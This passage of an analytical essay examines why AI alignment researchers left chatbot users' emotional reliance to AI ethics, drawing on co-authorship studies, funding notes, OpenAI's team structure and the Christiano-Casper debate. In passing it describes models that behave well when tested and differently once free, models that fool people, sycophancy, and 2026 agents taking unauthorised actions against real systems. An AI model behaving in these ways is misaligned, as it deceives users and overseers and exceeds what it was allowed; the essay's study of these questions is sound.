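Roytburg and Miller used the model to select papers and the keywords to label them. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and fewer than 10% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also scored authors, by combining the scores of their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

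In this network, 83.1% of links joined people in the same community, compared with about 50% if two groups of equal size mixed at random. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the communities is included in each community's figure but counted only once in the total. For every 100 links between the communities, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links were internal.

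However, 51% of the authors in the network had mixed scores, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated these people when they calculated the 83.1%. They can't have left them all out, because co-authors share the keywords of the paper they wrote together. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author could therefore never have written one together, and there would be no links between the communities. Roytburg and Miller must have counted some mixed authors as safety or ethics authors, and the result depends on the cutoff they chose.

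The shared keywords also inflate the figure. Suppose a psychologist and an engineer write their only two papers together, both about chatbots, and the only keyword in either abstract is "human feedback", which is on the safety list. Both count as safety researchers and their link counts as internal to safety, although they come from different fields. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors. Shuffling also breaks up the matching labels that co-authors get from shared papers, so the test can't distinguish the effect of shared keywords from a real preference for one's own community.

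### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the figures in the body of the paper are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, accounted for 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 1%, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0%.

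Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is extremely fragile because it depends on a few individuals. But when the field labels were shuffled at random, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4% of the paths and the top 1% for 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect most researchers to most others, whether they study safety, ethics or something else.

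The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide, though a modest one. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors they could connect in five steps, each from a person to one of their co-authors. They could connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, lower than for the mixed pairs. This suggests that AI ethics is a loose collection of subjects rather than a closed camp.

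This reveals little about research on chatbot users. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, mainly because they haven't been peer reviewed and could be counted twice, but a lot of alignment research appears only as preprints, company reports or forum posts. The study also included no conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers have studied for decades how people treat machines as social partners. It therefore can't show whether alignment researchers worked with the people who knew most about anthropomorphism.

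Neither of the printed keyword lists contains "anthropomorphism", "overreliance", "sycophancy" or "mental health". A paper on sycophancy might count as safety if its abstract mentions "honesty", and one on emotional reliance might count as ethics if it mentions "human autonomy" or "vulnerable populations". A paper about teenagers' attachment to companion chatbots that used none of the listed words would not appear in either category.

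Some alignment researchers helped write the 2021 survey by Weidinger and colleagues, which described harms to users, but most alignment researchers continued to leave those harms to others.

### The public quarrel

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert spending a year on safety research at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" communities "despise each other". A few months earlier, he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Häggström repeats the remark and considers it exaggerated, but truer than one might wish.

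In August 2022, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the hostility between AI ethicists and alignment researchers in a Vox article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. She portrayed AI ethics as especially concerned with privacy and bias, and alignment as concerned with losing influence over powerful systems whose goals nobody understands. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project republished, she wrote that ethicists thought alignment researchers ignored real problems and obsessed over future ones that might never arise. Many alignment researchers, she wrote, thought ethics work at the top laboratories was mostly public relations and did nothing to change the direction of AI development. She added that people in alignment often didn't even know which problems the ethicists were working on.

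Neither of Piper's descriptions includes psychological harm to users. An alignment researcher who knew little about AI ethics, and vaguely thought of it as the field for present-day harms, could leave emotional reliance to ethics researchers without checking whether any of them were studying it.

Piper quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI. In a thread of "spicy" opinions about AI policy, Clark (2022) complained that some people who work on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms of AI, and he called this very alienating. He was describing some policy specialists, so his remark doesn't show how many technical researchers had the same attitude. He also complained that anyone who raised alignment in public could expect abuse, including accusations of bigotry.

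Clark also thought people talked so much about problems like bias partly because they could measure and audit them, while nobody knew what to do about many of the long-term problems. By that reasoning, emotional reliance would also have received less attention, because companies had no standard test for it even though it was a problem with existing technology.

A commenter on LessWrong, in the discussion *Jack Clark on the realities of AI policy*, accepted that the alienation was real but pointed out that people worried about advanced AI also felt ignored and became more strident as a result. The commenter thought most longtermists valued at least some work on immediate problems, and urged them to say so instead of talking only about long-term risks because everyone else underrated these. If researchers did reason this way, their silence about chatbot users is weak evidence of what they believed.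 Someone could think emotional reliance was a serious problem and never mention it because she thought present-day harms already got enough attention.

The quarrel intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, whose authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

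Mitchell and her co-authors replied on the website of DAIR, the research institute that co-author Timnit Gebru had founded. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of deployed systems (DAIR, 2023). They also criticized the letter for leaving out worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

They did discuss anthropomorphism, arguing that language which exaggerates AI's abilities and gives it human traits deceives people into thinking there is a sentient being behind the text and leads them to trust ChatGPT's output uncritically, a form of overreliance. But they were criticising how people talk about AI, whereas much of the attachment in later cases came from how the chatbot itself talked. They wanted rules to ensure that people always know when they are encountering synthetic media, and to hold companies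 responsible for what their products write. Better labelling would not have helped Ms. A, who knew how language models work, but holding the company responsible for its chatbot's messages might have given it a reason to change them.

The reply also listed the people most affected by AI who should have a say in its future, including migrants, artists, gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering AI output, but it did not mention people who talk to chatbots. The leaders of the companies selling chatbots largely stayed out of the argument over the letter. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed it.

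### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The critics' claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from existing harms can be partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

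Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi first used separate ratings of likelihood and impact in the May experiment.

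The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

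If warnings of extinction distracted people, the ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The only fall was in perceived impact in May, and it was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested (p = 0.051). The June experiment didn't reproduce it. After the same correction, the only significant effects in the table are the two increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks and the February increase for immediate risks. In June, participants also rated immediate risks higher than existential ones, both in likelihood and in AI's capability to cause them.

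This is good evidence that five alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Years of one-sided coverage could still make people care less about present harms.

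The experiments also don't address much of the ethicists' complaint, which is about money, talent and political effort as well as public worry. Money spent on one risk can't also be spent on another, even though a person can worry about both. The immediate risks that most concerned participants were ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results don't measure concern for chatbot users specifically.

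Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They say that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, people who worry about extinction and campaign for stricter control of advanced AI have a practical reason to talk about emotional reliance, even if it is not the largest risk.

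### Disagreement and group loyalty

The quarrel was partly a disagreement about facts. Mitchell and her co-authors called powerful digital minds imaginary, while Christiano thought the risk from AI was substantial. People with such different estimates would choose different work even if they were on good terms.

Researchers also disagreed about methods. Roytburg and Miller describe a common criticism of AI ethics, that calls for justice or inclusion are often too general to implement when training a model. This criticism has some merit for chatbots. An engineer can reduce how often a model agrees with a false statement, but can't do much with a request to protect users' relationships until someone works out what to measure.

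Group loyalty better explains behaviour that these disagreements don't justify. People who believe that extinction is the greatest risk have a reason to work on it, but that doesn't justify being unaware of what ethicists study or assuming that their work is public relations. Nor does considering superintelligence a fantasy justify calling alignment researchers bigots. The evidence for this loyalty comes mostly from people such as Piper, Clark and Aaronson, who described what they had seen, so it can show that the hostility existed but not how common it was.

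The reception of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments was a small example of how the two sides could irritate each other even when they agreed about a finding. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that takes existential risk seriously, readily accepted their result. But it called Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in announcing the result obnoxious, and suggested she might be biased against her own conclusion.

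Piper compared the fields with climate science, where people who study today's warming don't usually condemn colleagues who study the distant future. The comparison is imperfect because climate scientists largely agree about what causes warming, while many AI ethicists doubt that the long-term danger exists.

Co-authorship patterns can't show which of these explanations applies. People may not write together because they disagree, because they dislike each other, or because they trained in different departments and never met. Hoes and Gilardi's results bear on whether concern for one risk displaces concern for another, which is a factual premise of the quarrel, but they don't explain why researchers chose their subjects.

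For emotional reliance, I think the habit of sorting problems by camp probably mattered more than the disagreement over whether superintelligence was coming. Researchers on either side could have studied how chatbots affect lonely people without settling that question. But if present-day harms belonged to ethics, and ethics meant bias and privacy, the subject didn't clearly belong to either camp.

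### What funders asked for

Funding criteria can keep subjects apart without any hostility. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about money for alignment research, begins by defining "AI alignment" as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". A chatbot that isolates its users fails that test, whatever it was trying to do, so this definition covers more than his better-known one about intent.

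He then said the money was for work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and that concerned existential risk from AI "having irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory". He explicitly excluded work on AI that merely caused short-term problems. Work on emotional reliance could therefore address a failure of alignment and still be ineligible.

One topic Christiano suggested was an agent that maximises its principal's rating of its work. He asked what the principal would have to be like for this to turn out well. If the principal is a user or rater, this is close to an abstract description of sycophancy. He also invited applicants to identify plausible alignment failures that nobody had yet discussed. A mathematician could probably have won support for a simple model of an assistant that learns to please a fallible judge, but a psychologist who wanted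 to follow 500 users of a companion chatbot for a year would have had to argue that the findings were relevant to humanity's long-run future.

Christiano expected the money to go either to topics outside usual machine learning research or to people with unusual backgrounds, and he said his list was far from complete, so he did not mean to exclude psychologists. A donor with limited money is also entitled to specialise. But problems arise when several funders exclude the same work and each assumes that somebody else is paying for it.

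One note isn't enough to show that this happened across the field. Roytburg and Miller say separate funding streams help sustain the divide, but they analysed papers and authors and had no data on grants. Critics in the quarrel did complain about donors' influence, however. Mitchell said the pause letter asserted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

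### How OpenAI divided the work

By late 2023, OpenAI had split its safety staff into three teams. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), one dealt with the risks of current tools, while Superalignment dealt with future systems more capable than humans. The third, Preparedness, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, worked on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

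In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Mądry distinguished the teams by who or what might do the harm. Safety Systems, the team for current tools, worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems. Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness also worried about bad people, but looked at how the things they could do with AI would change over time.

Mądry's summary was informal, so he may have left out work he knew his colleagues did. Even so, emotional reliance fits it poorly. A lonely user who talks to a chatbot every night is not exploiting it to hurt anyone. The chatbot might count as a bad AI, but Superalignment's announcement had left such harms to the company's other work, so by elimination they belonged to the team for current tools.

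OpenAI's descriptions of its new investment focused on more advanced systems. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that it was creating Superalignment and Preparedness as part of an effort to control and integrate AI systems "much smarter than us". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, expressed the hope that the team would keep finding excellent people who "really get AGI risk", meaning the risk from AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Recruiting there made sense for a team concerned with catastrophe, but it was also likely to attract people who already shared the forum's priorities.

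Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told the US Senate that the company wanted to think about both near-term and longer-term risks. His team's four priorities were persuasion tailored to the individual, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously. He mentioned bias, hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) and misuse when describing the company's other safety work, but he didn't mention emotional reliance in either place.

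Persuasion was the category that came closest to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined this as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, and set four levels:

| Level | How persuasive the model's output is |
|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or as a one-to-one conversation with an ordinary person |
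| High | As persuasive as someone who can change a whole country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below for persuasion after safety measures, so a chatbot no more persuasive than an ordinary person would pass. OpenAI had designed the scale to measure how strongly a model could influence people in general, with elections, scams and propaganda in mind. But an ordinary person might seriously harm a sleepless, grieving woman by telling her all night that her dead brother could return. Ms. A's chatbot didn't need to be exceptionally persuasive, because she was already vulnerable and had suggested the idea herself.

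The definition of catastrophe in OpenAI's framework was broader than its risk categories. It covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or lead to "the severe harm or death of many individuals". Read literally, this could include a chatbot that worsened psychosis or suicidal thinking in thousands of people. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for categories it had missed, so it had a procedure for making harm to users a category, though nothing in the document suggests that anyone was considering this.

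OpenAI's team for current tools was responsible for emotional reliance in principle, but its large remit also included fraud, bias and false answers. The team may have done useful work on emotional reliance that OpenAI never published. The clearest sign that the issue had low priority is that the company had no standard test for it until October 2025, some months after GPT-4o's flattery had publicly embarrassed the company.

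### The boundary starts to move

OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, and it announced that it would add tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. A standard test gives somebody at the company a score to explain before each release, but it doesn't set how bad the score must be to delay the release.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude describing the character and values it wants the model to have. In it, the company asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. A chatbot that encourages unhealthy dependence is therefore not behaving as its developer intended, which is a failure of alignment even in the narrow sense. However, training may not achieve the constitution's aims, as Sharma and colleagues' results for a preference model suggest.

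Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress or at risk of emotional reliance, reportedly joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. This was only one appointment, not a research programme, but it was the reverse of OpenAI's 2023 arrangement, which had kept such work outside the alignment team.

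## The case for a division of labour

Alignment teams that left users' wellbeing to others had a serious argument for doing so. Christiano made it in a short post in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded.

### A technical problem and a set of choices

In the post, Christiano kept his narrow definition of alignment, but with the designer in place of the operator, and presented alignment as a technical problem. If researchers solved it, developers could decide whether their systems produced sexual content or commented on politics, customers could choose between the resulting systems, and legislators could set limits. Christiano had personal opinions on these questions but didn't think it was his job as an alignment researcher to promote them. His one exception was that developers should not deploy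 systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

Companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. He worried that people who found this irritating might conclude that alignment meant inoffensiveness, and turn against the research that could prevent a catastrophe. One reader replied that this was already happening with image generators. Stability AI had retrained Stable Diffusion on pictures without sexual content, the new version seemed worse at drawing people, and the reader knew of someone who had bought expensive hardware to train their own model.

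Christiano called existing systems misaligned, since they often do things their designers didn't want, and he wanted researchers to use them to develop and test alignment techniques. He was most interested in training systems to be honest, which he expected to get harder and more important once people could no longer check what the systems told them.

Christiano's argument works better for political or sexual content than for emotional reliance. Customers reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotica, and those who dislike one company's answer can try another's. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot didn't choose to, and by the time she notices, the chatbot may have changed what she looks for in a product. Customers' choices may also be narrower than Christiano hoped. A commenter pointed out that if only a few companies can afford to train the best models, they could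 all give their models a similar outlook. Christiano thought this would be illegal if the companies were following their own preferences rather than their customers', and that it would at least make them a political target.

A chatbot that tries to keep users dependent against its designer's wishes is still misaligned by his definition, so that problem remains one for alignment researchers. Under the post's argument, it falls to customers and regulators only when the company wants users to be dependent.

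### Casper's reply

Casper called his response "a reply but not an objection". He agreed that inoffensive chatbots could cause a backlash, but he resisted the general idea that work on existential safety has nothing to do with near-term applications. He wrote that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, for the same reason that health and economic development do. By solving them, researchers would also learn lessons they could use when the stakes are higher. To improve recommender systems, for instance, they would have to learn to separate what people really want from what they seem to want. Laws on discriminatory AI would create institutions that could later obstruct the release of dangerous systems. Casper also argued that people who work on present harms ought to be allies of the existential safety community, and that dismissing their work turns them into critics.

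Casper's list of near-term applications included self-driving cars, search engines, AI weapons, cybersecurity, unemployment and bias, but not the effects of chatbots on the people who talk to them. He offered the list only as examples, but the omission suggests that even an alignment researcher who argued for engaging with present harms did not readily think of this one. His point about recommender systems also applies to chatbots, because the developer of a companion chatbot needs to know whether a user who keeps coming back is getting what she truly wants.

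The two men disagreed most about backlash. Casper thought it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that neglecting near-term work was the bigger cause. His evidence was a growing number of prominent critics and several conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. That is too little to support such a strong claim, but the story of one person buying hardware is no better evidence for the other side. A commenter on Casper's post argued that existential safety researchers most need to influence the technology enthusiasts who build AI, many of whom see campaigners against bias as scolds. On that view, building ties with people in AI ethics could lose these researchers support in the AI laboratories.

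But that argument is about politically divisive subjects, and few people in a laboratory would defend a chatbot that tells a psychotic user she isn't crazy. Protecting users can still make some of them angry, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed. Those users were objecting to a company's decision about its product, and Christiano wanted such anger to be directed at decisions of that kind.

### Anomaly detection and self-driving cars

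Christiano replied in the comments that he agreed with most of this. He thought some near-future applications of alignment were plausible top priorities for altruists. However, he wanted to be clear about what he personally was working on, because research needs clear goals and because he might otherwise mislead people.

Christiano gave the example of his research on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model has produced an ordinary-looking output for unusual internal reasons. "Anomaly detection" also sounds like a way to help a self-driving car cope with an unfamiliar road. A reviewer who read the research that way would find many of its technical choices strange, and trying to satisfy that reviewer would damage the research. Other readers might support the work because they hoped it would prevent car crashes, and he thought it would be rather dishonest to benefit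 from their mistake.

Casper was surprised that a tool for superhuman systems wouldn't also be useful for cars. Christiano said he mainly had two failures in mind. In the first, an AI understands the world very differently from people, and answers their questions by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what is true. The two answers usually match, but they differ if the AI finds a way to fool people permanently. In the second, an AI recognises that it is being tested, behaves well, and then acts differently once it believes it is free. Neither is likely to be serious for a car, whose developers can check its beliefs about the road against the road itself. Cars also have more pressing problems, and he wrote that if ARC had wanted to fix them, it should have found out which failures mattered most.

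Casper replied that any misaligned model behaves badly on some set of inputs, so a tool that finds well-hidden flaws should find others too. Another participant gave the counterexample of a tool that detects whether a model is telling the truth as it understands it. Such a tool would be little help with self-driving car crashes, which usually happen because the car lacked the ability to drive safely, not because it had the ability and didn't use it. Casper answered that the underlying technique could be used to detect things other than truthfulness. They ended up agreeing that research that improves a technique in general helps with many problems, while research that adapts it to one problem may help only with that one.

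Self-driving cars support Christiano's argument better than chatbots do, because a developer can easily find out whether a car hit something but has no comparable way to check whether months of reassurance did a user any good. A model that says what a person would say, or would like to hear, is already a problem for someone who asks it whether her dead brother has left her messages. Research on the first of Christiano's two failures could therefore help chatbot users even if it never helped drivers.

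In other respects, the case of chatbots supports his view. He said that his research dealt almost entirely with very simple aspects of what people want, and that inferring the subtleties of human values was not a significant part of it. Emotional reliance involves many subtleties, such as how much comfort is too much for a particular person, so it would be a mistake to judge ARC's theoretical work by whether it helped lonely people.

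### Judging research by its purpose

Christiano's point about evaluation has a drawback, which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) bring out in *What Is AI Safety?*, one of the most thorough arguments against dividing the field. They propose that a project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Work to reduce emotional reliance would then qualify. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

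Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. If the field is only about future catastrophes, these experiments count as safety research only with the added premise that their lessons will carry over to future systems. Two teams could run nearly the same experiments, and only the one that stated this premise would belong to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, because the premise is independent of what the experiments contribute and the people who state it will mostly be those who already believe catastrophe is what matters.

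Each argument is sound for a different kind of research. Readers need to know which distant problem ARC's theory addresses before they can assess it, but they can assess a study of whether a deployed chatbot misleads its users without any mention of superintelligence.

One worry is that work on catastrophe would suffer in a field that covered every harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete on its merits, though they suspect it wouldn't win. They also argue that a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent will prevent more harm than one that excludes some projects in advance. This is true almost by definition if the community can rank projects reliably, but the earlier comparison of extinction research with user harm showed that one untestable assumption can change the result a hundredfold.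 When rankings are unreliable, projects with quick and measurable results tend to get chosen, so there is a case for setting aside some people to work on catastrophe regardless, and an equally good case for setting aside others to follow chatbot users for several years.

### How a community should split its effort

A more general defence of specialisation comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and have two methods, one more promising than the other. Each chemist rationally picks the method that gives her the better chance, so they all pick the same one. If that method fails, the whole community fails, although a few chemists trying the other method might have succeeded.

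In one version of his model, *n* people using a method have a probability of success of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly additional people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their probabilities add up. If there are *N* chemists in total, the best number to assign to the better method is:

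*n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k*

Suppose the better method has a *p* of 0.6, the other has 0.3, and *k* is 0.05. If 100 chemists all use the better method, their chance of success is about 60%. The formula assigns 57 of them to the better method and 43 to the other, which raises the chance to about 83%. With only ten chemists, the formula assigns more than ten to the better method, so all of them should use it. That gives them a chance of about 24%, compared with 20% if they split evenly.

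A large community should usually divide its effort, while a very small one may do better to concentrate. In the 2010s, alignment researchers could reasonably have seen their community as very small. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. For those, strengthening an established group may be better than starting a tiny one elsewhere. This favours giving money for user studies to an existing psychology department over hiring one psychologist into a team of engineers.

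However, both of Kitcher's methods aim at the same goal, and everyone can recognise the correct structure when somebody finds it. Preventing an AI takeover and preventing emotional reliance are different goals, so success at the first could leave lonely users no better off. His model supports variety within alignment research, including unusual theoretical work like ARC's, better than it supports leaving harms to users to another field.

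His story also shows a risk of relying on specialisation. Each chemist made a sensible choice, yet nobody worked on the second method. Christiano's comparative advantage was a good reason for his own choice of work, but if everyone with the relevant skills has a similar reason to work on something else, the neglected problem will still get too little attention.

### Who is equipped to study users

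Defenders of the division can reply that people in other fields have the relevant skills. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes tests of what a model can produce from tests of how it affects the people who use it. Tests of effects on users always need human participants, and harms that appear only after long or frequent use require studies that follow people over time. According to the review, simulating participants is too immature a method to inform responsible decisions. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have run studies on people for decades, whereas a machine-learning engineer would have to learn how to recruit volunteers, choose a sound measure of loneliness, and recognise when a participant is in danger.

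This is probably the best argument for the division as it applies to chatbots. It shows that alignment researchers need other people's expertise, but not that the harm is other people's responsibility. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) separates those two ideas. Half of the ten researchers who wrote it work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in the system safety tradition, which developed around nuclear power and aviation. It aims to reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level, and harm has almost always meant physical damage to people, property or the environment.

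Fearnley and colleagues want to limit what AI safety covers. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and help people who lose their jobs. They would leave systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic institutions, to AI ethics alone, because these harms depend on politics and culture in ways that engineers' risk assessments can't capture. But they count psychological harm, like physical injury, as a safety issue.

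They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress. A system that sometimes frustrates people can still be safe, because safety depends on whether the likelihood and severity of the harm are acceptable. To show that existing methods could handle such harm, they drew a "bow-tie" diagram for abusive output from a chatbot. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes, such as poor monitoring by developers, on the left and its consequences, from minor to major psychological harm, on the right. Engineers then add controls on both sides, such as more adversarial testing to prevent the event and limits on use to reduce the damage if it happens.

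An abusive message fits the diagram easily because it is a distinct event. Emotional reliance develops without a single defining moment, so an engineer would have to choose one, perhaps the week in which a user starts cancelling plans to stay with her chatbot, and would need help from someone who understands dependence. Fearnley and colleagues say that safety assessors will need to work with mental health professionals, and note that a similar collaboration succeeded when environmental damage became part of safety assessments. A field can evidently take responsibility for a kind of harm while relying on experts from other fields to help address it.

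### Keeping the concepts apart

Some defenders of the division worry more about confused language than about who does the work. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warned that people build large alliances by blurring terms such as "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety". Readers on LessWrong agreed, and one was frustrated that junior researchers used "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably, since either can exist without the other. If a company reports that its chatbot has become "safer" because it flatters users less, people shouldn't take this as evidence that the model wouldn't resist being shut down.

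Critch also argued that no technical advance in safety or alignment is good for humanity in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. This is much less comfortable for a specialist than his first point. When researchers find better ways to make AI do what companies want, companies almost immediately use them to release products sooner. Critch offered no simple rule for telling good research from bad, and said researchers would have to think through how particular people and institutions would use their work.

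Chatbots illustrate this. Training on human feedback began as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into assistants pleasant enough for hundreds of millions of people to use. A more reliable technique would help a company that wants its users to be well and one that profits from their emotional attachment equally. An alignment researcher can keep the two concepts separate, as Critch asks, and still need to know which of those companies will use the technique.

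### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, took unauthorised actions against real computer systems. This is the best evidence so far that alignment researchers were right to pay so much attention to what models are trying to do. Christiano had written in the comments on his post that a takeover seemed most plausible once people deployed models as agents and sent their text to a computer as commands. He added that a few years earlier, one could perhaps have answered that people only asked these models questions.

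The incidents make it hard to maintain that research on models' goals was about imaginary machines, though they don't establish that a more capable system would try to take over the world. An agent may exceed its instructions because it has learned a bad goal, or because the instructions were ambiguous or its test environment was badly secured. If every alignment researcher had switched to studying emotional reliance in 2021, companies would probably have understood the agents involved even less well.

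The same events make "long-term" a poor name for that research. Agents acting outside their instructions are already a problem with real victims, so timing no longer distinguishes this harm from harm to chatbot users. A researcher can still put misbehaving agents first on grounds of severity, because they might eventually do far more damage. The incidents also make the boundary that Casper and Christiano discussed less clear, since Casper's 2022 list of near-term applications already included cybersecurity.

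### What a division of labour needs

Dividing the work makes sense only if someone is responsible for each part and has the staff, money and authority to get a product changed. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* suggests that developers take the main responsibility for testing what their models can produce. It considers companies that build applications best placed to test the effects on users, partly because they may hold the data on how people use the product, while governments and other outside groups can often best study the effects on society. A company that both trains a model and sells it as a chatbot would be responsible for testing the model's output and its effects on users.

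When the review appeared in October 2023, there were few tests of effects on users, and most evaluations covered only models' outputs. *AI safety on whose terms?*, the Social Science Research Council's extract from an article in *Science*, described major AI companies as reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Where this happened, alignment researchers who left harms to users to those teams were relying on a shrinking staff.

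A public body could take responsibility for what companies neglect. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* highlights a US government committee's advice that the country's AI Safety Institute should address broader societal concerns as well as the engineering of models. But an institute would depend on companies for access to users' conversations with chatbots.

Findings also have to pass in both directions between the parts of the work. Suppose psychologists discover that people who talk to a companion chatbot late at night for several months tend to stop calling their friends. The company's engineers need to know which features of the conversations predict this decline before they can build a test and adjust the training. The psychologists then need to know what the engineers changed and to follow up with the users, because the chatbot's replies might improve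 while users still don't call their friends.

Researchers can specialise without meeting this condition. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified four ways in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers commonly deal with one another: radical confrontation, disengagement, "compartmentalized coexistence" and "critical bridging". Compartmentalised coexistence is peaceful and lets everyone specialise, but the psychologists' discovery might never reach the engineers. Researchers in the two fields rarely write papers together, which suggests that this would be a real danger.

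*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found several research problems that AI ethics and AI safety already share. It recommends "critical bridging", which means building on such problems while acknowledging that ethics has mostly dealt with tangible harms and safety with anticipated ones. Roytburg and Miller also call for shared research programmes and venues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would like companies to merge their teams, but neither proposal requires this. Two separate teams could share one test for emotional reliance, provided that someone was responsible for running it and could delay a release when a model failed.

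## Sycophancy: studied as a property of models, missed as a harm to users

Sycophancy is one harm to chatbot users that alignment researchers did study closely. They predicted it in 2021, measured it in commercial chatbots by 2023, and traced part of it to training on human feedback. Even so, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and none of the tests it ran beforehand measured sycophancy.

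### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user wrongly claims to have disproved the theory of relativity. During the model's training, raters compared pairs of answers to messages like this, one agreeing with the user and the other correcting them. If raters chose the agreeable answer 56% of the time when the two were otherwise equally good, the training data slightly favor agreement.

The reward model turns this preference into a gap between the two answers' scores. The usual formula for the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is:

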